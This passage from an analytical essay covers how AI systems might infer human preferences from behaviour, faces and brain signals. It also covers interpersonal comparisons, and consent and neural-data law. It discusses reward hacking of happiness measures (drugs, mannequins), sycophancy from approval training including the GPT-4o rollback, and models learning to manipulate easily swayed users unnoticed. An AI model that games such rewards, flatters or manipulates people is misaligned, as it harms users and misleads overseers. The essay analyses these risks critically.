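June Ku proposes reading preferences from the brain instead. Her *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for the set of beliefs, values and rules for choosing (a "decision algorithm") that best describes what the brain is doing. According to the outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, translating a brain state into beliefs and values and then running the algorithm must give the same result as letting the brain run and then translating. Among the algorithms that pass this test, the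 AI favours those that describe the brain compactly, explain much of what it does, and portray the person as coherent and rational.

Ku has the AI refine the resulting values by simulating many ways the person could go on thinking and giving more weight to those in which she better meets her own standards for deciding what to value. If the craving is bad by the smoker's own standards, it should count for little.

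A causal model of the brain could settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. It might show that Lee Sedol was searching for a winning move, or that the colleague was resisting an urge that nobody else could notice. But it wouldn't rule out the perverse alternative, because someone could relabel every state we call wanting to win as wanting to lose, reverse the rule for choosing, and predict every neuron's activity equally well. Ku's requirement that the person be interpreted as rational and Russell's assumption about obvious choices both exclude this alternative, but the theorist assumes them rather than deriving them from the evidence.

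A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* goes further, arguing that preferences are part of our model of a person, not something in the brain. A being that knew the position of every particle in a person's head could predict which button she would press without using the idea of wanting. The commenter adds that a thermostat's switch may turn on a heater or an air conditioner, so examining the thermostat alone won't reveal whether it is meant to warm or cool the room. Ku replies that a physical state really is a desire if it plays the right role, and that a brain can refer to outside things through its own reasoning about what causes its sensations.

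Even if Ku is right that desires are real, the choice of criteria can change which desires the AI infers. A smoker could be modeled as preferring to smoke and merely talking about quitting, or as preferring to quit and having a faulty habit. The AI's choice between these models may depend on how much weight it gives to compactness and how much to modeling her as rational, and more detail about her neurons might not settle that choice.

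Ku's method is also hypothetical for now, since nobody has a complete causal model of a brain or close to the computing power it would need. Ku expects a workable version to rely on approximations and ordinary data about people. It would then use much the same evidence as Russell's method, but the AI would differ in what it takes that evidence to show.

### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

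An AI that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against each other. Russell suggests it could maximise a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, and Ku would combine them with a rule that finds a kind of centre of gravity.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that comparisons of preference satisfaction between people are either impossible or implausible. He was criticizing the theory that a person's well-being consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. A preference is satisfied when the world is as she prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied or even knows about it. Since morality requires us to compare how well off people are, Hausman concludes that the theory is wrong about well-being if it can't supply credible comparisons.

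Suppose first that Anna and Carla can only rank outcomes from best to worst. To say that Anna's preferences are better satisfied, we would have to show that her situation is higher in her ranking than Carla's is in hers. We could count the outcomes above and below each situation, but the count depends on how finely we divide outcomes. For example, we could treat a job by the sea as one outcome or as a hundred. Ku's proposal has a similar problem. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter notes that treating two outcomes as one would change the distances between people's rankings, and therefore the compromise. Ku replies that the first version assumes something else has supplied the right list of outcomes.

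Now suppose their preferences also have strengths, which we can measure with gambles. Carla might be indifferent between her present life and a coin toss between the best and worst lives she can conceive, which puts her life at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If Anna would accept such a gamble only with at least a 70% chance of the best life, hers is at 0.7. Hausman argues that anyone who takes the theory literally must then say that Anna's preferences are better satisfied than Carla's. No preference is satisfied at the bottom of the scale, so one person's bottom can't be lower than another's.

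If Carla learns to imagine an even better life, a quarter further up her scale, the score for her present life drops from 0.5 to 0.4 (0.5 ÷ 1.25). This implies that imagining a better life has made her worse off, which is hard to believe.

Brain data could help to establish what Anna and Carla prefer, but not to compare how far their preferences are satisfied, because satisfaction depends on the world, including what executors do. Suppose that Carla's brain responds twice as strongly as Anna's whenever she thinks of something she wants. This doesn't show that her preferences are twice as strong, because nothing in either woman's preferences is a reason to count a unit of brain response equally in both. If we count it equally because a stronger response means a stronger feeling, we are comparing feelings again.

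*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how Edgeworth built people's capacity for pleasure into his mathematical model of them. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he took it as an axiom that every such increase has the same value, whoever feels it. If Anna can distinguish 10 levels between neutral and her worst toothache, and Carla can distinguish 20, then by this axiom Carla's worst toothache is twice as bad as Anna's. But Carla may instead notice finer differences within the same range of pain. A hedonimeter that counted noticeable steps would give the same readings in both cases.

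Kahneman and colleagues are more hopeful about comparing feelings between people. In the colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated .67 with the patient's own, and they take this as a sign that people share a scale. But a correlation can't show that two people's units are the same size. They also suggest that the neutral point, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, is the same experience for everyone. If so, an assistant with time to help only one person could at least tell that Anna feels bad and Carla doesn't.

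## Using measured feelings to steer an AI

Even if an assistant can tell that Anna feels bad and Carla doesn't, its engineers still have to decide how to use that measurement. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed using such measurements as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts itself to collect more. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what those machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, which would get a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they weren't.

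Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug or enormous numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy this measure. He added that the machine would seem to work well as long as it lacked the power to make the mannequins.

### Smiling figures and a euphoric drug

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. The machine later encounters a molecule-sized smiley face. Two ways of sorting pictures fit the training pictures perfectly, but only one counts this face as a smile. A person rejects the molecule because she knows what the category is for, but the pictures don't show that purpose.

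Hibbard (2006) replied, in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than people are, and that it wouldn't mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people. He is surely right about the obvious cases. But a recogniser that is very accurate on the scenes it is normally given can still fail when a machine searches for scenes that score well. If it wrongly classifies one scene in a million as blissful, a machine that can choose among a billion scenes will have about a thousand such errors available, and some of those scenes may be much easier to produce than a happy person. The machine might also be able to tell a figure from a person and still make the figures, because its reward comes from the recogniser.

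The drug raises a different problem, because it can happen even if the recogniser makes no mistakes. Hibbard (2003) answered this objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, arguing that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, freedom and friends, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted. Hibbard said that he himself values something as simple as the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet this never leads him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

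The reply works against drugs that people later regret. If a good family life scores 7 out of 10 every year, it totals 280 points over 40 years, while a drug that gives one year at 10 and 39 years at 2 totals only 88. But a drug that kept someone at 10 for all 40 years would total 400, so looking further ahead would make the machine more likely to choose it. Hibbard rejects the doll because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but the machine would choose by the score alone.

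Replacing the camera with a brain sensor would rule out the mannequins, which have no brain activity to record, but the machine could still use the drug or stimulate the person's brain with electrodes. Even a perfect sensor would give the drug a high score, since the drugged person really would feel wonderful. As the previous section argued, she might still have preferred not to take it.

In 2004, Hibbard revised the proposal so that one set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's idea of human happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it, and another would learn how to act. This would help if the world changed in ways the original training pictures didn't cover. But Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then have a reason to produce agreement by whatever means was easiest.

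Hibbard also complained that the same argument would defeat any definition of value that a machine can measure. That seems largely true when a powerful machine maximises a fixed quantity, which is a reason to look for another way to use the measurement.

### Learning from faces

Nobody has built anything like Hibbard's machine, but researchers have trained small agents on people's reactions. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that drove badly. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers tied the viewers' pay to the taxi's score so that they benefited when it did well. A neural network then learned to predict the points from the viewers' head and facial movements.

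Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the faces next to a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of event. On average, they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and the best of them got about 78%. The faces evidently contained some information about the points, but most of these observers picked up little of it.

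The network also worked live with ten new viewers. In nine sessions, the taxi scored better than one driving at random. In seven, it ended up assigning the highest probability to a ranking of events that leads to the best driving. But random driving is an easy baseline to beat, and asking the viewers could have produced the same ranking.

The viewers' pay determined what they wanted. Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead let people form their own preferences in *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*. They filmed players through their webcams during two rounds of *Space Invaders* with a computer-controlled partner, which came over to help early in one round and late in the other. Of the 194 players whose data they used, 116 preferred the late helper, 50 preferred the early one and 28 had no preference.

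The researchers scored their programs with F1, averaged over the three possible answers. A program that always answers "late" is right 60% of the time but has an F1 of only 0.25. The best score using only the players' survey answers was 0.52. Adding facial and head movements raised it to 0.56, and adding game events raised it to 0.60.

Even the gain of 0.04 may be partly luck, because the researchers reported the best of several versions of each program and tried many more versions with facial data than without. One of their four types of program did worse with facial data. The survey had also asked how much the players liked their partner's behaviour, which is close to asking for the preference itself. So the experiment gives some evidence that facial data can supplement people's answers, but no evidence that it could replace them.

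### Learning from signs of error in the brain

When people notice a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response called an error-related potential. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down without hitting obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability, p, that an observer had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p on top of its rewards and penalties for the task.

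In the last third of training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the brain signal and never without it. An arm that also got a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path succeeded 54% of the time. The brain signal therefore provided much, but not all, of the benefit of the hand-designed reward.

The researchers replayed EEG from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot make mistakes, so nobody was watching this arm. The experiment is evidence that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with a person who gets bored, looks away or disagrees with the engineers about what counts as an error.

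Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) then varied the signal's weight, α, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. At each step, they added α × (0.5 − p) to the ordinary reward.

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

Results varied widely within each row, so the small differences mean little. But when the brain signal had the most weight, the arm did worse than with no brain signal. It also had the fewest collisions at that weight, and Kim and colleagues think amplifying a noisy signal made it too cautious.

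The formula suggests another possible reason. An observer sees few errors when the arm hardly moves. If p is 0.2 when the arm is idle, then with α at 0.5 the arm collects 0.15 points at every idle step. With a large enough weight, those points can add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. This would be a small and harmless version of Yudkowsky's problem, in which the easiest way to get a good reading is to do something nobody wanted.

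A brain signal can also guide an AI without training it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded ten people as they judged computer-generated images. Their best decoder distinguished satisfaction from dissatisfaction with about 81% accuracy, after the researchers had discarded trials in which people changed their minds. In their system, if the decoder classifies the user's response to an image as "unsatisfied", a model rewrites the request and generates another image. The decoder doesn't identify what is wrong with the image, so the model has to rewrite the request without that information.

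Zhang and colleagues report that users' satisfaction rose on average compared with the baseline. The benefit would shrink as image generators improved. If a user already likes 90 of 100 images, and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of both the good and the bad ones, it would reject 8 of the 10 bad images along with 18 good ones. People who can type would do better to type, but the researchers mainly have in mind people who can't, such as some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), for whom even a crude signal might be valuable.

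### Reinforcement learning from human brain

In January 2026 Donoso proposed using brain data to train large AI models. Companies already train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers for which the prediction is high. Donoso's "reinforcement learning from human brain" would add a recording:

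1. A person reads an answer and rates it while an EEG cap or an fMRI scanner records her brain.
2. Researchers turn activity in regions associated with value, such as the ventral striatum, into a single number, B.
3. They may train another model to predict B for answers that nobody has read in a scanner, since the chatbot will produce far more answers than people can read.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers get a high combined score.

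For a request x and an answer y, the combined score is

r(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here r is the predicted rating and α is the weight on the brain signal. The last term compares the probability of the answer under the new chatbot, π, with its probability under the original, π₀. It penalises the new chatbot for drifting too far from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty.

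This is a proposal, and Donoso describes the paper as theoretical. The paper mentions the EEG experiment with images as possible early support, but that experiment did not change the image model's weights. The experiment shows that EEG contains information about satisfaction. For the proposal to work, training on such a signal must also produce a better model.

We can work out what the formula would do in a simple case. The chatbot that maximises the average score gives each answer with a probability proportional to

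π₀(y|x) × exp((r + αB) ÷ β)

Suppose the colleague asks about her business plan, and the original chatbot is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer has a rating of 7 and a brain signal of 1. The flattering one has a rating of 6, but its brain signal is 4 because praise is pleasant to read. If β is 1 and the brain signal has no weight (α = 0), training would reduce the flattering answer's share from 50% to 27%. If α is 0.5 instead, training would raise that share from 50% to 62%.

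Brain data could reduce an AI's flattery or increase it, depending on which signal researchers extract and how well they can interpret it. Someone might rate a smooth answer highly while her brain shows signs of doubt, and Donoso suggests giving less weight to ratings made without confidence. But a number labelled "value" could reflect how pleasant an answer is more than how useful it is.

### Flattery from optimised approval

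Training on a simpler sign of approval, users' ratings, may already have helped make one AI model more flattering. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

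OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. The measure of approval worked as intended, since people did approve of the answers.

Later research suggests that this wasn't limited to one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. A company that trained its next model on these ratings would reward the answers that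 had made people less willing to make peace.

Training can also produce flattery that is hard to spot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked only the average conversation would probably miss this.

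A direct measure of feeling might make the problem worse. The colleague can press thumbs-down when she realises that a compliment is empty, but she can't so easily stop herself from enjoying it. A reward based on her pleasure would leave out that realisation, which in this case is the more useful part of her reaction.

### Using a feeling as evidence

An AI can treat measured feelings as evidence about what a person wants, together with her words and choices, rather than as a reward. Stuart Russell recommends treating behaviour this way. Cui's taxi, for example, used viewers' reactions to update the probability of each ranking of events, then drove in the way that would get the most reward under the most likely ranking. A smile could change the taxi's estimate of a passenger's value, but the taxi wasn't rewarded for the smile itself.

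Suppose an AI assistant starts with a 50% probability that a colleague wants short summaries of her meetings rather than long ones. It sends a long one, and she frowns. If she frowns at 40% of long summaries when she wants short ones, and at 20% when she wants long ones, the probability that she wants short ones rises to 67%. She then writes that the summary was useful. If she would write this 90% of the time when she wants long summaries, and 30% of the time, out of politeness, when she wants short ones, the probability that she wants short ones falls to 40%. This assumes that the frown and the remark are independent of each other once her preference is known. Because the probability is still close to 50%, the assistant has a reason to ask her.

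Now suppose the assistant adds a joke that makes her smile 80% of the time, whichever summary length she prefers. If smiles were the reward, the assistant would learn to tell more jokes. If smiles are instead evidence about which length she prefers, this smile doesn't change the probability, because it was equally likely either way. An AI that uses feelings as evidence therefore gains nothing by producing them artificially, as long as it correctly accounts for its own influence. Similarly, if everyone who takes the drug looks blissful, a blissful face is no evidence that someone wanted to take it.

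That condition is hard to meet. If engineers built in the assumption that a smile always means approval, the assistant would mistake a smile at the joke for approval of the summaries. An AI might also learn to change what people want, if its goal were to satisfy whatever preferences they ended up with. And an AI that became certain too early would stop asking and act on a mistaken estimate. Using feelings as evidence removes one incentive to manipulate people, but the AI still needs a goal that doesn't reward changing what they want.

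How much an AI should rely on facial expressions also depends on the situation. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people aged 22 to 90 talked to a small humanoid robot. They tended to look serious and concentrated even when they reported positive emotions. A language model that analysed what they said was significantly more reliable than software that read their faces. An assistant trained on livelier conversations would have mistaken much of this concentration for displeasure.

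The same robot was also instructed to steer each conversation towards an emotion such as surprise, disgust or anger, without ever naming it. Participants' reports afterwards varied widely, so the robot did not have precise control over what they felt. Still, the experiment combined measuring a feeling and trying to cause it in one system, and an AI rewarded for a measured feeling would have a strong incentive to use the measurements to help it cause that feeling.

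### Whether alignment needs brain data

Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Some researchers hope brain data could help, and a 2023 neurotechnology workshop discussed the idea. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers using such interfaces to convey people's values to an AI in more detail than speech or typing allows. Donoso argues that ratings show only the outcome of a judgement, while brain data may also show hesitation, effort and the alternatives a person considered.

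Donoso cites a useful test for such proposals, which is that brain data is worth collecting if it becomes cheaper than behavioural data or if it contains information that can't be obtained from behaviour. fMRI is far from meeting the first condition, though adding a simple EEG cap to a rating session might not cost much. The second condition is plausible for people who can't speak or move, and for reactions that people don't notice in themselves. It is less plausible for a healthy person's opinion of a summary, since she can say what she thinks.

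Critics can object that the main difficulty is giving an AI the right goals, not informing it about people's feelings. Language models already have the information that people dislike being deceived or drugged. If an advanced AI did either, the likelier cause would be that its training had given it some other goal, which a detailed record of people's feelings wouldn't correct. Such a record could even help the AI manipulate people by showing which approaches work on them. According to the LessWrong post, an interface that can write to the brain as well as read it would also give a hostile AI a direct way to control people.

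The other main argument against building mind reading is that people could misuse it. An employer could test loyalty, and police could get answers from someone who had chosen to stay silent. A government could look for dissent that people can now keep to themselves. Cui and colleagues warn that even their face-reading method could help someone infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics without their consent, or make political messages more persuasive. The inventors' good intentions wouldn't prevent misuse, because a decoder would work for anyone who owned it.

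These objections don't apply equally to every device. An EEG cap that lets a paralysed patient reject an image allows her to do something she couldn't do before, and she can take it off or ask someone to. A cheap sensor that read strangers' feelings reliably would benefit whoever pointed it at them. The decoders described in earlier sections usually need hours of cooperation from the person they are trained on, which is currently a strong protection. Researchers have good medical reasons to want decoders that work on new people without calibration, but such decoders would remove that protection.

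### Consent and the law

Consent is harder to obtain for these measurements than for a questionnaire. Cui and colleagues told their viewers only that their reactions were "being recorded for research purposes" and explained the rest afterwards, because people who know an agent is learning from their faces may start to perform for it. An assistant in daily use would face the same conflict, since a user who knows it responds to her frowns may frown on purpose, but she can't agree to this use of her expressions without knowing about it.

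Donoso counts it as an advantage that future discoveries could let researchers extract new signals from existing brain recordings. But this also means that a volunteer who agrees today to a study of how she judges chatbot answers can't know what someone could infer from her recording in ten years. Donoso accepts that training AI on brain data would almost certainly need stronger consent procedures than training on text does, and clear rules about who owns the data. Brain research already has many such safeguards, but researchers have collected most recordings for science or medicine rather than to train AI, so Donoso calls for a new evaluation of the risks.

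Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout by an employer. The ban applies even if employees consent. A company in the EU therefore couldn't use a camera to infer whether an employee was angry at her desk, even to make its AI assistant more helpful to her.

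Under the guidelines, the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat, so it doesn't cover software that detects annoyance in the text of her emails. The Act also doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so the ban doesn't cover detecting them. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings further duties.

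Other laws protect the recording instead of the inference. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws, but the laws differ in what they cover. Colorado's law covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. California's covers measurements of nerves throughout the body, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Data from a wristband that detects sweating therefore arguably falls under California's definition but not Connecticut's.

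California's definition of neural data also excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. If a company could conclude from either an EEG cap or a camera that the colleague was miserable, only the cap's recording would count, although the conclusion would be equally private.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, comes closer to protecting the conclusions drawn about a person's feelings. Its guidance on mental privacy also covers other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity, and advises against non-medical use by children. The recommendation isn't binding, so each country decides whether to turn any of it into law.
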